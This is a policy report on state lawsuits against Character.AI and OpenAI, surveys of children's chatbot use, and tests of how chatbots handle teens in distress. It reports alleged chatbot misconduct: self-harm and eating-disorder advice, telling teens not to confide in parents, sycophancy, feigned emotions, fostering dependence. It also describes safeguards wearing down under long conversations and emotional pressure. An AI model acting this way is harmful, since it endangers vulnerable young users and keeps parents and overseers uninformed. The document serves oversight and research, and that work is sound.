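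A state that wins can obtain civil penalties and a court order changing how the company operates. The penalties generally go to the government, not to bereaved parents. Kentucky is asking for $2,000 for each wilful violation, and the penalty for disobeying a later court order can reach $25,000 per violation. The total depends heavily on how the court counts violations. Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, said that tens of thousands of people in the state use Character.AI, WKMS (2026) reported. If a court found one wilful violation for each of 10,000 users, the penalty would be $20 million. A New Mexico jury imposed its $375 million penalty on Meta under a law of this kind.

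Families can sometimes sue under these laws too, as Megan Garcia did in Florida, but a private plaintiff generally has to show that the company's conduct caused them a loss.

The First Amendment may also be less of an obstacle for the states than for the families. A company has little constitutional protection for misleading claims about its own product, so a court can rule on an advertisement without deciding whether a chatbot's replies are speech. This advantage is limited to deception claims, because a state that calls the replies themselves unfair faces the same free-speech defence as the families.

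### Kentucky's suit against Character.AI

Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) described Coleman's suit as the first chatbot-harm case brought by a state. Several states had been investigating Character.AI since Garcia sued in 2024, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Kentucky's *Complaint* names the company and its two founders as defendants, but not Google.

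Coleman alleges that the company designed its characters to attract children and make them emotionally attached. Some were modelled on figures from *Paw Patrol*, *Bluey* and *Sesame Street*. Others called themselves psychologists, therapists or doctors and gave minors mental-health advice.

The allegations about safeguards are more concrete, and several concern problems the CHATBOT Act is meant to address. Until late 2025, the company relied on the birth date a user typed in to determine their age. In March 2025 it introduced Parental Insights, a weekly report on how long a teen spent with each character. Parents couldn't see what the characters had written, and a teen could allegedly stop the reports by changing the email address on the account. The state also alleges that the content filters were unreliable. When a reporter posing as a 16-year-old talked to a character that promoted anorexia,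 a warning appeared only after the character had given harmful advice, and the conversation continued.

Coleman also dismisses the company's decision to end open-ended chats for minors. He alleges that children can still gain access by entering a false birth date and that the company could reverse the policy at any time. A state might want a court order even after a voluntary change because the company could undo it.

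For the deception claim, the state has to compare the company's promises with how its product behaved. Some of the statements Coleman quotes are too vague to help much, since a company can say it takes safety "seriously" without promising any particular result. Others are more specific. In early 2024, for example, the company's website said its product "should never produce responses that are likely to harm users or others," but a defence lawyer could argue that "should" describes an aim. The state may do better with what the company left out, because Coleman alleges that the company never told parents about the sexual conversations or the encouragement of self-harm. To prove that this was deliberate, the state would need to show what the company knew.

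Evidence on that point may exist, but the public cannot see much of it. The company gave Kentucky documents under a confidentiality agreement, and the state blacked out passages of the complaint, including many examples of harmful chats. The most detailed accounts of injury in the public version concern Sewell Setzer in Florida and Juliana Peralta in Colorado. Coleman's lawyers took these accounts largely from the families' own complaints and a *60 Minutes* report. According to that report, Juliana mentioned her intention to kill herself 55 times and the app never alerted her parents. These passages repeat existing allegations and do not independently confirm them.

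Privacy is a larger part of Kentucky's case than it was of the families' cases. Coleman alleges that Character Technologies collected children's names, ages and emotional disclosures without parental consent, then used the conversations to train its model and earn subscription revenue. One of the five counts relies on a Kentucky data-protection law that took effect on 1 January 2026, a week before he sued. The law gives extra protection to data from *known* children under 13. Coleman alleges that the company tracked usage by age group, including users who had declared themselves under 13, which would weaken any defense that it never checked ages and so could not have known.

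The state is seeking penalties, the company's profits from the alleged violations, and a permanent ban on further deceptive or unfair practices. The company said it would continue to defend its technology and its commitment to user safety, according to WKMS.

Coleman has also sued TikTok under the same Act, alleging that the company used addictive features and misled the public about children's safety. In February 2026 another Kentucky trial court refused to dismiss that suit, according to State AG Report's *TikTok Can’t Scroll Past Kentucky’s Lawsuit*. The judge in the Character.AI case does not have to follow that decision, but it shows that the theory can survive an early challenge.

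No ruling on the allegations against Character.AI had emerged by early December, according to Bot Mutiny's *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (2026). The company's bankruptcy complicates Kentucky's case less than the families' cases. Bankruptcy's automatic pause on lawsuits generally does not stop a government from enforcing its consumer-protection law, so Kentucky can keep seeking a court order and a ruling on penalties. It would have to collect any money from the company through the bankruptcy court. The founders are not in bankruptcy, which may make the claims against them more valuable. Kentucky has also joined other states in opposing the sale of users' chats.

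### Florida's suit against OpenAI

In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, alleging safety risks in ChatGPT. The investigation before the suit was at least partly about violence. The law firm Faegre Drinker described an inquiry in May into ChatGPT's connection with the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Investigators had recently widened the inquiry to include a homicide at the University of South Florida. The accused killer in that case had also used ChatGPT. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying ChatGPT had given only factual answers available from public sources and had not encouraged or promoted illegal activity.

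The CHATBOT Act would do little about such crimes by adults, so Florida's action is weak evidence that states and senators were responding to the same problem. But the later state suits overlap considerably with the Act.

### The eight suits of 14 October

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI on the same day, each in its own state's courts. They coordinated the suits and share the same outside lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix found large identical passages in the complaints. The eight attorneys general did not arrive at their allegations through separate investigations. All except Arizona's are Republicans, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), and the group is much smaller than the 42 attorneys general who sued Meta in 2023.

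The states mainly allege that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that ChatGPT was safe when it was not. They treat OpenAI's age ratings of 12+ and 13+ as part of that message. An age rating is a better target than a general slogan because a parent can act on it directly. The states also allege that children can easily get around some of ChatGPT's safeguards, and that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent or adequate steps to identify which users were children.

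They accuse ChatGPT of promoting or assisting suicide and violence and, in some cases, of failing to discourage them. The difference between assisting and failing to discourage could decide a family's suit, as the contrast between Adam Raine's and Juliana Peralta's chats suggests. The difference matters less to a deception claim, because a parent told that a product is safe for teenagers would want to know about either.

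The states make different allegations about harm to children. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT encourages teens to share personal information with it and sometimes discourages them from telling parents, friends or the authorities, according to Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*. The Raines similarly allege that ChatGPT advised Adam against confiding in his mother. Iowa alleges that ChatGPT coaches people to kill themselves or hurt others while pretending to be compassionate. Its attorney general, Brenna Bird, said OpenAI was "hurting kids". Montana also brings a claim under its privacy law.

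Many of the other allegations have little to do with children. The states complain of dangerous medical advice, poor tax advice and damage to critical thinking. They also object to AI agents acting against their users' wishes, and Iowa has a separate count about how OpenAI tests such agents.

The states want courts to order changes to ChatGPT, stronger protections for its users, penalties and damages. Some also want limits on self-improving AI models unless the models can be shown to align with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). A judge could order better age checks using existing evidence about ChatGPT, but deciding whether a future model shares human values would be a very different task.

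OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many rivals lack, but acknowledged that no system is perfect. It cited parental controls and break reminders. In August it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, a version with stricter safeguards. It also said that users must be at least 13 and that it would work with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company."

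OpenAI added that nearly nine in ten teens who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information, skill-building or productivity, and that teens average under 15 minutes a day on it. These figures are useful evidence about ordinary use, but the average can be low even if a small group uses ChatGPT very heavily, as Adam Raine allegedly did. OpenAI's newer safeguards could persuade a judge that a broad court order is unnecessary, but they don't show that the company's earlier claims about safety were true.

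The states are hopeful partly because of Meta's August settlement, which Levy put at $18 billion. It resolved claims by nearly every state and committed Meta to stronger child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram. OpenAI faces far fewer states so far.

### Texas asks for more

Nine days after the eight states sued, Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton filed suit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. He alleges deceptive trade practices and violations of the state's SCOPE Act, a children's online safety law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT Safety and Minors' Access* (2026). Among other things, he alleges that ChatGPT falsely presents itself as having human emotions to win users' trust.

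Paxton wants OpenAI to block minors from ChatGPT entirely, whereas the CHATBOT Act would let them use it under a parent's control. Klibanoff (2026) reported in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* that Paxton also wants a court-appointed evaluator to approve new models. He seeks penalties of $10,000 per violation, five times Kentucky's figure, according to WBAP's *Paxton Sues OpenAI And Sam Altman Over Suicide Claims, Seeks ChatGPT Ban* (2026). OpenAI did not immediately comment.

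Paxton was running for the US Senate at the time, with financial support from Elon Musk, whose company makes the rival chatbot Grok. Klibanoff noted that Texas had taken no action against Musk, although Grok had drawn criticism for producing sexual deepfakes, including some of children. The allegations against OpenAI may still be true, but this is a reason not to infer from Paxton's choice of defendant that OpenAI's chatbot is the most dangerous.

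### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiries

The Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer-protection agency, has investigated chatbot companies without accusing them of harming children. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Character Technologies and Meta, to explain how they test companion chatbots for effects on minors, what they tell parents and how they make money from engagement. It used a power that lets it study an industry without suspecting any particular company of breaking the law.

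The commission's 2026 investigation is more serious. CBS News reported in October that the agency had confirmed issuing subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer-protection violations. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, which go beyond companionship and children. A subpoena compels a company to produce evidence but is not a formal allegation that it broke the law. The agency would make that allegation only if it brought a case, and it may instead close the matter or negotiate a settlement.

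## How many children use chatbots, and for what?

Most American teenagers use chatbots, as the sponsors of the CHATBOT Act said. The sponsors also said that a large percentage of children do, which is true of 9- to 12-year-olds, but the main national surveys leave out children under 9. The most common uses are schoolwork, information and fun. Most of the families' lawsuits concern the use of chatbots for company or comfort. Estimates of how many teens use them this way range from about one in eight to nearly three in four, largely because researchers asked different questions.

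### How many teenagers use chatbots

The best-documented figures come from *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026). The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan research organisation, surveyed 1,458 US teens aged 13 to 17 and a parent of each between 25 September and 9 October 2025. When asked whether they ever used an AI chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Copilot or Character.AI, 64% of the teens said yes. Ben's Bites' *A survey of 1,458 US teens* reports that 28% of them used chatbots daily, 59% used ChatGPT and 9% used Character.AI. Pew reached the teens through their parents, but 449 of the 2,067 eligible parents would not let it contact their child, and nobody knows whether those teens use chatbots more or less than others.

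Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that campaigns for children's safety online, got higher figures six months later. Its *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) surveyed 1,204 people aged 9 to 17 from 18 to 26 March 2026 and found that 71% of those aged 13 to 15 and 77% of those aged 16 to 17 had used a chatbot. Growth in use probably explains some of the difference, but the wording may matter too. Common Sense asked "Have you ever used", which covers a teen who tried ChatGPT once, while Pew's "Do you ever use" suggests a continuing habit.

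Common Sense also reported that 86% of 9- to 17-year-olds used AI and 24% used it daily. These figures aren't comparable with Pew's because they cover every kind of AI, including the summaries Google shows with its search results.

OpenAI has said that teens average under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. In a more recent Common Sense survey, young people who had used AI the previous day had spent about an hour on it, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026). Both figures could be right, since OpenAI's average presumably includes days when a teen doesn't open ChatGPT.

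### What teenagers use them for

Pew asked teens whether they had ever used a chatbot for each of eight purposes. It also asked parents whether they would be okay with their teen doing so.

| Purpose | Teens who had done this | Parents who would be okay with it |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for information | 57% | 79% |
| Help with schoolwork | 54% | 58% |
| Fun or entertainment | 47% | 69% |
| Summarising an article, book or video | 42% | 64% |
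| Creating or editing images or videos | 38% | 66% |
| Getting news | 19% | 50% |
| Casual conversation | 16% | 28% |
| Emotional support or advice | 12% | 18% |

Unless otherwise noted, percentages are shares of all teens or parents surveyed, including those who don't use chatbots or have never heard of them. Among teens who use chatbots, 25% had used one for casual conversation and 18% for emotional support. Of all teens surveyed, Black teens were more likely to have used one for emotional support (21%) than Hispanic (13%) or White teens (8%).

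Teens' use of chatbots for schoolwork has grown quickly. In 2024, 26% of teens told Pew they had used ChatGPT for it, according to The Star's *More than half of teens use chatbots for schoolwork, survey finds* (2026). The 54% in the table covers all chatbots, not only ChatGPT, but most teens who use any chatbot use ChatGPT, so the broader question probably explains little of the rise. By August 2026 the figure for AI of any kind was 70%, according to Common Sense Media's *Teens Who Use AI for Schoolwork Are Handing Off Critical Thinking* (2026). The Digital Wellness Lab's *How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect* (2026) found that learning and finding information were by far the most common uses among teens in the United States, Brazil and France.

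### Why estimates of companionship differ so much

A survey from a few months before Pew's made companionship look far more common. It found that 72% of teens had used an AI companion, the figure behind the headline of Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025). CSBA's *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions*, a summary for California's school boards, adds that 52% used one at least a few times a month and 13% daily.

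The gap comes mainly from what counted as a companion. Common Sense Media (2025) told teens to leave out tools that only help with homework, but to count ChatGPT or Claude if they used either as a companion. The two surveys covered the same ages, so their questions can be compared.

| | Common Sense Media | McClain and colleagues, for Pew |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | April and May 2025 | 25 September to 9 October 2025 |
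| Sample | 1,060 teens aged 13 to 17 | 1,458 teens aged 13 to 17 |
| Subject of the question | "Digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want" | Chatbots "like ChatGPT, Copilot or Character.ai" |
| General assistants | Count if a teen uses them as companions | Count for any use |
| Result | 72% had used one | 64% used one; 16% had done so for casual conversation |

The results are hard to reconcile. Common Sense found more companion users than Pew later found users of any chatbot, even though anyone who has used ChatGPT or Character.AI as a companion has used a chatbot. Common Sense's figure for *daily* companion use, 13%, is also close to Pew's figure for teens who had *ever* had a casual conversation with a chatbot.

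The most likely explanation is that some teens counted their ordinary use of ChatGPT as companion use. Robb, who co-wrote the Common Sense report, told Education Week (2025) that he wondered about this because the percentage was so high. He still thought many teens were using companions. Common Sense's definition was defensible because teens do use general assistants as companions. Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) pointed this out, and the Raines allege that their son used ChatGPT this way. But the definition left each teen to decide when a conversation with ChatGPT became companionship.

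The share of teens who use chatbots for company is probably above Pew's 16% but well below 72%. Pew's figure may be too low because a teen who role-plays with a fictional character might have chosen "for fun or entertainment" instead of "casual conversation".

### Asking for help with feelings

Two peer-reviewed surveys by researchers at the policy research organisation RAND and several universities asked specifically about distress. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 in November 2025. Of these, 19.2% said they had ever sought a chatbot's advice about their mental health when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed, and 42.8% of those users did so at least monthly.

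The 19.2% includes young adults, who were the most likely to say yes. Among those aged 12 to 17, the figure was about 16%, not far above Pew's 12%. Before weighting, 23 of the 229 respondents aged 12 to 14 had sought such advice, compared with 83 of the 448 aged 15 to 17.

*Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice* (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025), by the same team, reported a lower rate, 13.1%, among 1,058 people of the same ages. The later article describes this as a rise of almost half in a year, but the earlier survey took place in February and March 2025, only about eight months before the later one. Use probably did rise, but part of the increase may be due to differences between the surveys. The earlier survey's question did not mention stress, and its results gave more weight to 12- to 14-year-olds, who seek this advice least.

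Stress covers a wide range of situations. Arjun Sharda, a 15-year-old from Texas, told NPR that he was so scared of failing a chemistry test that he kept asking ChatGPT whether he would be OK. Both he and a teenager in Adam Raine's position could truthfully answer yes to the RAND question.

The largest figure comes from Common Sense's March 2026 survey, in which 37% of 9- to 17-year-olds who used AI had used it for "discussing your feelings or personal problems". That is about 32% of everyone surveyed. The wording covers a quarrel with a friend as well as a crisis, and only 13% of AI users discussed feelings with it at least weekly. When Common Sense asked all the children whom they would talk to first about their feelings, 56% picked a trusted adult, 32% a friend and 5% a chatbot. Among the least happy children, 16% picked a chatbot.

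The JED Foundation, a mental-health charity, surveyed 5,500 students aged 9 to 17 and found that 90% had used a chatbot, according to NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026). Nearly two-thirds used one for schoolwork and also as a companion or when stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed. This figure combines companionship with use during distress, so it doesn't show how common either is.

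### Children under 13

Most popular chatbots, like ChatGPT, have a minimum age of 13, but many younger children use them. In Common Sense's March 2026 survey, 58% of 9- to 12-year-olds had used a chatbot.

In October 2026, Common Sense Media published *Tech and Media Use by Tweens and Teens*, a separate survey of 1,211 people aged 9 to 17. Nearly half of the 9- to 12-year-olds had used a chatbot or companion. The share was 36% at age 9, 55% at 11 and 73% at 13. The lower overall figure for 9- to 12-year-olds does not necessarily mean that use fell, because the later survey covered free time and might not have counted a child who used a chatbot only in class. In the March survey, 47% of the 9- to 12-year-olds who used AI did so on a school computer or tablet.

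Regular use is less common, with 26% of 9- to 12-year-olds using AI in their free time at least weekly, compared with 47% of teens. Common Sense also reported that 17% of 9- to 12-year-olds used AI daily, but that figure includes search summaries, so the share who talk to a chatbot every day is presumably smaller.

Estimates for younger children are less certain than those for teens. Researchers need a parent's permission to survey a child, and a 10-year-old who broke a service's age rule may not want to admit it on a questionnaire that came through a parent. Younger children may also have trouble telling a chatbot from other software. Common Sense gave its respondents a definition with examples and tested the questions on six young people first, which should have reduced the confusion. Company records would not remove the uncertainty, because they list children who enter false birth dates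 as older.

The sponsors' claim of a "large percentage" is well supported for 9- to 12-year-olds. The bill also covers children under 9, but none of these surveys included them, so the claim is untested for that age group.

### How much parents know

In Pew's survey, 51% of parents said their teen used chatbots, 18% said their teen did not and 28% were unsure. The remaining few had not heard of chatbots. But 64% of teens reported using them, so even if every parent who said yes was right, about a fifth of teen users had a parent who didn't know. More parents were unsure than said no, so the gap may be due more to uncertainty than to parents wrongly believing their teen didn't use chatbots.

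A parent can know that a teen uses ChatGPT without knowing what the conversations are about. The parent may have approved it for homework help, unaware that it also answers questions about loneliness. In Pew's survey, 58% of parents were not okay with their teen getting emotional support from a chatbot, the only one of the eight purposes that a majority opposed. Forty-two percent of parents had never talked with their teen about chatbots.

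In the newer RAND survey, 63.3% of the young people who had sought mental-health advice from a chatbot had told no one, 28.0% had told a friend and 16.4% had told a trusted adult, such as a parent, teacher or doctor. Some were aged 18 to 21 and had less reason to tell their parents, so the figures may overstate secrecy among minors. But Common Sense's March survey found a similar reluctance among 9- to 17-year-olds. Of those who used chatbots, 17% said one had shown or told them something they felt was not okay or not meant for their age, and only a third of that group told a trusted adult the last time it happened.

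### What young people say they gain

Help with schoolwork is the best-supported benefit. About half of all the teens in Pew's survey said chatbots had been at least somewhat helpful for completing schoolwork, only 3% said they had been of little or no help, and the rest had not used them for it. But students can complete an assignment without learning from it, and one teen in ten did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help. Some teens use chatbots in ways a teacher might encourage. Sharda has them write practice test questions, which he answers himself. McKenzie Craig, a 17-year-old from Massachusetts, told NPR that she asks for feedback on her essays and for help deciding which task to do first when she feels overwhelmed.

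Another reported benefit is conversation practice. In Common Sense's March survey, 40% of young AI users had used AI to practise conversations or social skills, rising to 47% among those who found it hard to make friends. In the 2025 companion survey, about two in five users said they had applied in real life skills they practised with a companion, according to CSBA. That is encouraging, but it rests only on users' own judgement. Four in five companion users spent more time with real friends than with companions.

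Most young people who ask a chatbot about their mental health find the advice helpful. In the newer RAND survey, 25.0% called it very helpful and 66.7% somewhat helpful. McBain and colleagues caution that these ratings may reflect sycophancy, since users may like flattering advice whether or not it is good.

A chatbot can also answer when no adult is available, or when a child is too embarrassed to ask one. In Common Sense's March survey, 57% of young AI users had asked it about their health or body, and 12% of all the children surveyed said they would ask a chatbot about such things before any person. The RAND researchers suggest that low cost, immediate answers and a sense of privacy attract young people who are unlikely to get counselling. Among US adolescents with major depression in the past year, 40% had received no mental-health care. But respondents who had talked to a doctor about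 their mental health in the previous six months were more likely than others to have asked a chatbot too, so chatbots seem to supplement professional help for some young people.

Of the children in Common Sense's March survey who had discussed their feelings with AI, 39% said a chatbot had told them where they could get mental-health support. Among those who were often or sometimes lonely, 48% said so.

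## How do chatbots respond to a child in distress?

Researchers test chatbots by posing as teenagers, or having software do so, and grading the replies. In tests published in 2026, ChatGPT generally refused to give teens information about self-harm methods. But chatbots often missed indirect signs of suicidal thoughts, and ChatGPT often failed to point a teen in trouble to a hotline or a professional.

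A chatbot can fail by supplying something dangerous, as the Raines allege ChatGPT did, or by replying kindly and doing nothing else, as Juliana Peralta's parents allege of Hero. The first failure was prominent in older tests. The review *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* reports that in 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used the profile of a 13-year-old struggling with self-harm and received harmful content 44% of the time. It adds that newer models respond much better to direct statements about suicide.

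### Eighteen chatbots and a simulated teenager

The most extensive recent test, *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026), covered 18 chatbots, including versions of GPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios about teens aged 13 to 17. One language model then played the teen for up to 20 exchanges, and another graded the chatbot's replies against 22 safety criteria. The researchers also varied the teen's behavior, so the teen might agree to talk to a parent in one version of a scenario and refuse in another. They ran 32,555 conversations in total.

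The scenarios ran both with and without a hidden instruction to the chatbot. The instruction, based on OpenAI's published rules for users under 18, included the teen's age range and directions to put safety first, discourage emotional dependence and encourage support from trusted people.

| Criterion | Failure rate without the instruction | Failure rate with it |
|---|---|---|
| All 22 criteria | 43.3% | 24.9% |
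| Avoiding emotional dependence | 54% | 15% |
| Keeping romantic and sexual boundaries | 26% | 5% |
| Refusing help with substance misuse | 56% | 22% |
| Responding to indirect signs of suicide risk | 52% | 52% |
| Responding to self-harm | About 75% | About 75% |

The instruction worked best against behaviour it expressly forbade. It did not improve replies to indirect signs of suicide risk, presumably because a chatbot can miss a hint even when it has the information that its user is 14. On emotional dependence, many replies improved only from a fail to a partial pass.

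The choice of chatbot mattered more than the instruction. Without the instruction, failure rates ranged from 14.0% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol to 62.4% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Some chatbots produce written reasoning before they reply, which let the researchers check whether a chatbot had noticed the danger. Noticing it helped little unless the chatbot also planned every step the situation required. Chatbots failed 66% of the time when their reasoning missed the risk, 58% when it identified the risk but left out at least one required step, and 14% when it included all the steps. Chatbots that deliberately skipped a step nearly always did so because the teen had refused help. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reported a similar pattern in other research, where chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to refer users to help.

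Mock and colleagues counted a chatbot as failing a criterion in a scenario if it failed in *any* version of that scenario. This pushes up the overall rate, so 43.3% is not the share of conversations that went wrong. They also reached the models through interfaces for software developers, so the results leave out some of the consumer apps' protections, such as alerts to parents. No teenagers checked whether the simulated messages sounded real, though clinicians rated a sample as mostly or very realistic.

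The automated grader is another source of error. It matched the majority of clinicians on 91% of judgements, but most of those were about whether a criterion applied. The researchers could compare only 58 judgements about the quality of replies, and agreement on these was moderate.

### ChatGPT on a 13-year-old's account

*ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), from Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, tested the ChatGPT app itself with more than 4,000 prompts, about half sent before OpenAI launched its teen version on 18 August and half afterwards. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental-health prompts called for a crisis resource. The table shows how ChatGPT replied to those 201 on accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

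| What the reply did | Before the teen version | After |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the teen to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave any hotline, professional or general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the teen to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The institute concluded that support for teens in crisis fell short and in some ways got worse. The fall from 77% to 74% was only about six prompts. The decline in hotline referrals was larger, but it was concentrated in prompts about depression, mood, mania and psychosis. For prompts about suicide and self-harm, ChatGPT named a hotline 77% of the time, down from 88%. It gave some kind of resource for 88% of those prompts in both periods, leaving about one in eight without any.

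ChatGPT also stopped asking most of its safety questions. Before the launch, nearly every reply to a crisis prompt contained a question, often about whether the teen was in immediate physical danger. Afterwards, only 13% of replies contained one. Clinicians ask such questions to judge urgency. But the Raines' lawyers criticise ChatGPT for ending replies in ways that prolong conversations about suicide, and a company trying to address that complaint might remove useful questions too. Replies still often ended with an offer to keep talking.

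ChatGPT did better on eating disorders and sex. It refused to give a 13-year-old a minimum calorie target or to help her hide her behaviour from her mother, and it refused every request for romantic or sexual role-play. Its limits on violence were weaker. In one test it said it would not role-play a violent scene, then did so in the next sentence. It also wrote "You don't have to stop talking to me" to a teen whose friends worried about how much the teen used it.

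The institute rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18. The rating reflects the severity of possible harms as well as how often they occurred, so it does not contradict GPT-6.1 Sol's having the lowest failure rate in Mock and colleagues' test without the instruction. The institute acknowledges that a change to the underlying model, rather than the teen version, could explain the differences between the two periods. It did not measure how often its graders agreed. According to its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026), the institute receives some funding from companies whose products it evaluates, though it says it has full editorial independence.

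Common Sense Media (2025) and a Stanford laboratory tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI in November 2025. They found that all four had improved at responding to explicit talk of suicide but consistently failed to recognise other mental health conditions that affect young people.

### How to read a failure rate

Tests like these can prove that a chatbot is capable of a failure and estimate how often it happens with a given set of prompts, but they can't show how often real children encounter it, because researchers fill the tests with crises. Suppose a chatbot mishandles a quarter of crisis conversations, and one in every thousand conversations with teens involves a crisis. It would then mishandle a crisis in one of every 4,000 conversations with teens. Researchers can measure the failure rate in a test, but they need the company's data to learn how often crises occur.

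A test of a chatbot's replies can't show what a teen would do after reading them. The teen might ignore a hotline number, or might call a friend even if the chatbot didn't offer a hotline.

Grading rules also differ. Mock and colleagues' rule is strict, but the rule in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026), which tests companion chatbots in 20-turn conversations, can be lenient. If ten of a user's messages showed some risk of suicide, a chatbot that ignored seven and underestimated the risk in the other three would still count as having "partially recognized" the risk. The same conversation could therefore score very differently on the two tests.

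### How safeguards weaken in long conversations

OpenAI has acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken in long conversations, a problem that worries the CHATBOT Act's sponsors. *Helping people when they need it most* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that ChatGPT might correctly give a hotline number when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but "after many messages over a long period of time" give an answer that breaks its safety rules.

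Each time a user sends a message, the software gives the model the conversation so far, up to a maximum length, and the model writes a reply that fits it. A statement about suicide makes up most of that text when the conversation has just begun but only a small part of it after 200 messages, and models do not use every part of a long text equally well.

Late in a long conversation, the text a chatbot responds to includes many of its own replies. If it has already made a small concession, or stopped mentioning a hotline because the user objected, its next reply is likely to follow the same pattern. Sycophancy, the tendency to go along with the user, adds to this. The chatbot may then answer a question it refused at the start if the user words it more mildly. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) reports that a safe first reply does not guarantee safe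 later ones, and suggests uneven attention and accommodation of the user as possible causes.

Chatbots can drift into unsafe replies within a few turns. *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026) tested three models with 50 simulated patients in conversations of up to 20 rounds. The chatbots overstepped a safety boundary after an average of 9.21 turns when the patients followed a fixed progression, and after an average of 4.64 when the patients adjusted their approach to the chatbot's replies.

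Mock and colleagues separated the two by copying a conversation at the point where a chatbot refused a request. In one copy the teen accepted the refusal, and in another the teen kept asking and applied emotional pressure. Without the safety instruction, pressure raised the failure rate by 11.9 percentage points on substance misuse and 11.8 points on diagnosing mental illness. With the instruction, the increases were 4.0 and 9.9 points.

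A chatbot can also miss distress because the user reveals it gradually, even if its safeguards have not weakened. For *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026) wrote a 21-message conversation about everyday tasks, such as cooking and replying to a friend. They added five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse, either all in the last message or spread throughout. Mental health support workers defined a good reply. Both versions were the same length, so length alone could not explain any difference in the replies.

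| Models | Met the standard when the signs came together | Met it when they were spread out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4, Llama 4 Maverick | 26–59% | 3–6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5 | 68–97% | 59–87% |

The scenarios were not specifically about minors, but teens may reveal distress in the same way, such as by mentioning poor sleep in one homework question and missed meals in another. The Claude models' results suggest that developers can reduce this problem considerably.

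Limiting how much of a conversation a chatbot can see might slow drift, but it could also make scattered signs of distress harder to connect. Peart and colleagues describe an experiment by Liu and colleagues in which three chatbots received the same user messages in three forms. The chatbots intervened appropriately 41.7% of the time when the messages arrived separately, with no earlier messages to draw on, 50.0% when they formed a five-turn conversation, and 87.5% when the researchers combined them into one prompt.

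OpenAI says it has largely fixed the decline in safety during long conversations. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), the company estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in such conversations. OpenAI designed the test itself, though it chose examples likely to cause failures. In an assessment from the same month, Common Sense Media still found that ChatGPT became less safe in extended conversations.

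### What the companies changed

OpenAI made most of its changes after the Raines sued in August 2025.

| Date | Change to ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | OpenAI begins sending some conversations that show acute distress to a different model |
| September 2025 | Parental controls, including alerts about possible self-harm |
| October 2025 | OpenAI announces that it has updated the default model to respond better to distress |
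| January 2026 | OpenAI says it will estimate users' ages and apply protections to those who seem to be under 18 |
| February 2026 | OpenAI withdraws GPT-4o |
| May 2026 | Update to recognise risk that builds up during a conversation |
| August 2026 | ChatGPT for Teens |
| September 2026 | Parent alerts about eating disorders |

The different model is a "reasoning" model, which works through a problem before replying. OpenAI said such models apply its safety rules more consistently, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025).

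Parental controls let a parent receive alerts, turn off ChatGPT's memory and set hours when the teen can't use it, according to OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025). The teen has to agree to link the accounts. The teen can unlink them later, but ChatGPT then notifies the parent, as eWeek's *ChatGPT Now Has Safety Features For Teens* explains. Parents cannot read the conversations, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*, whereas the CHATBOT Act's family accounts would let them.

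OpenAI tried to replace GPT-4o, the model at issue in the first eight lawsuits, when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Some users attached to the older model objected, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. The company removed it from ChatGPT six months later. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that clinicians had found 52% fewer undesirable replies from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. Those clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time across the mental-health topics they reviewed.

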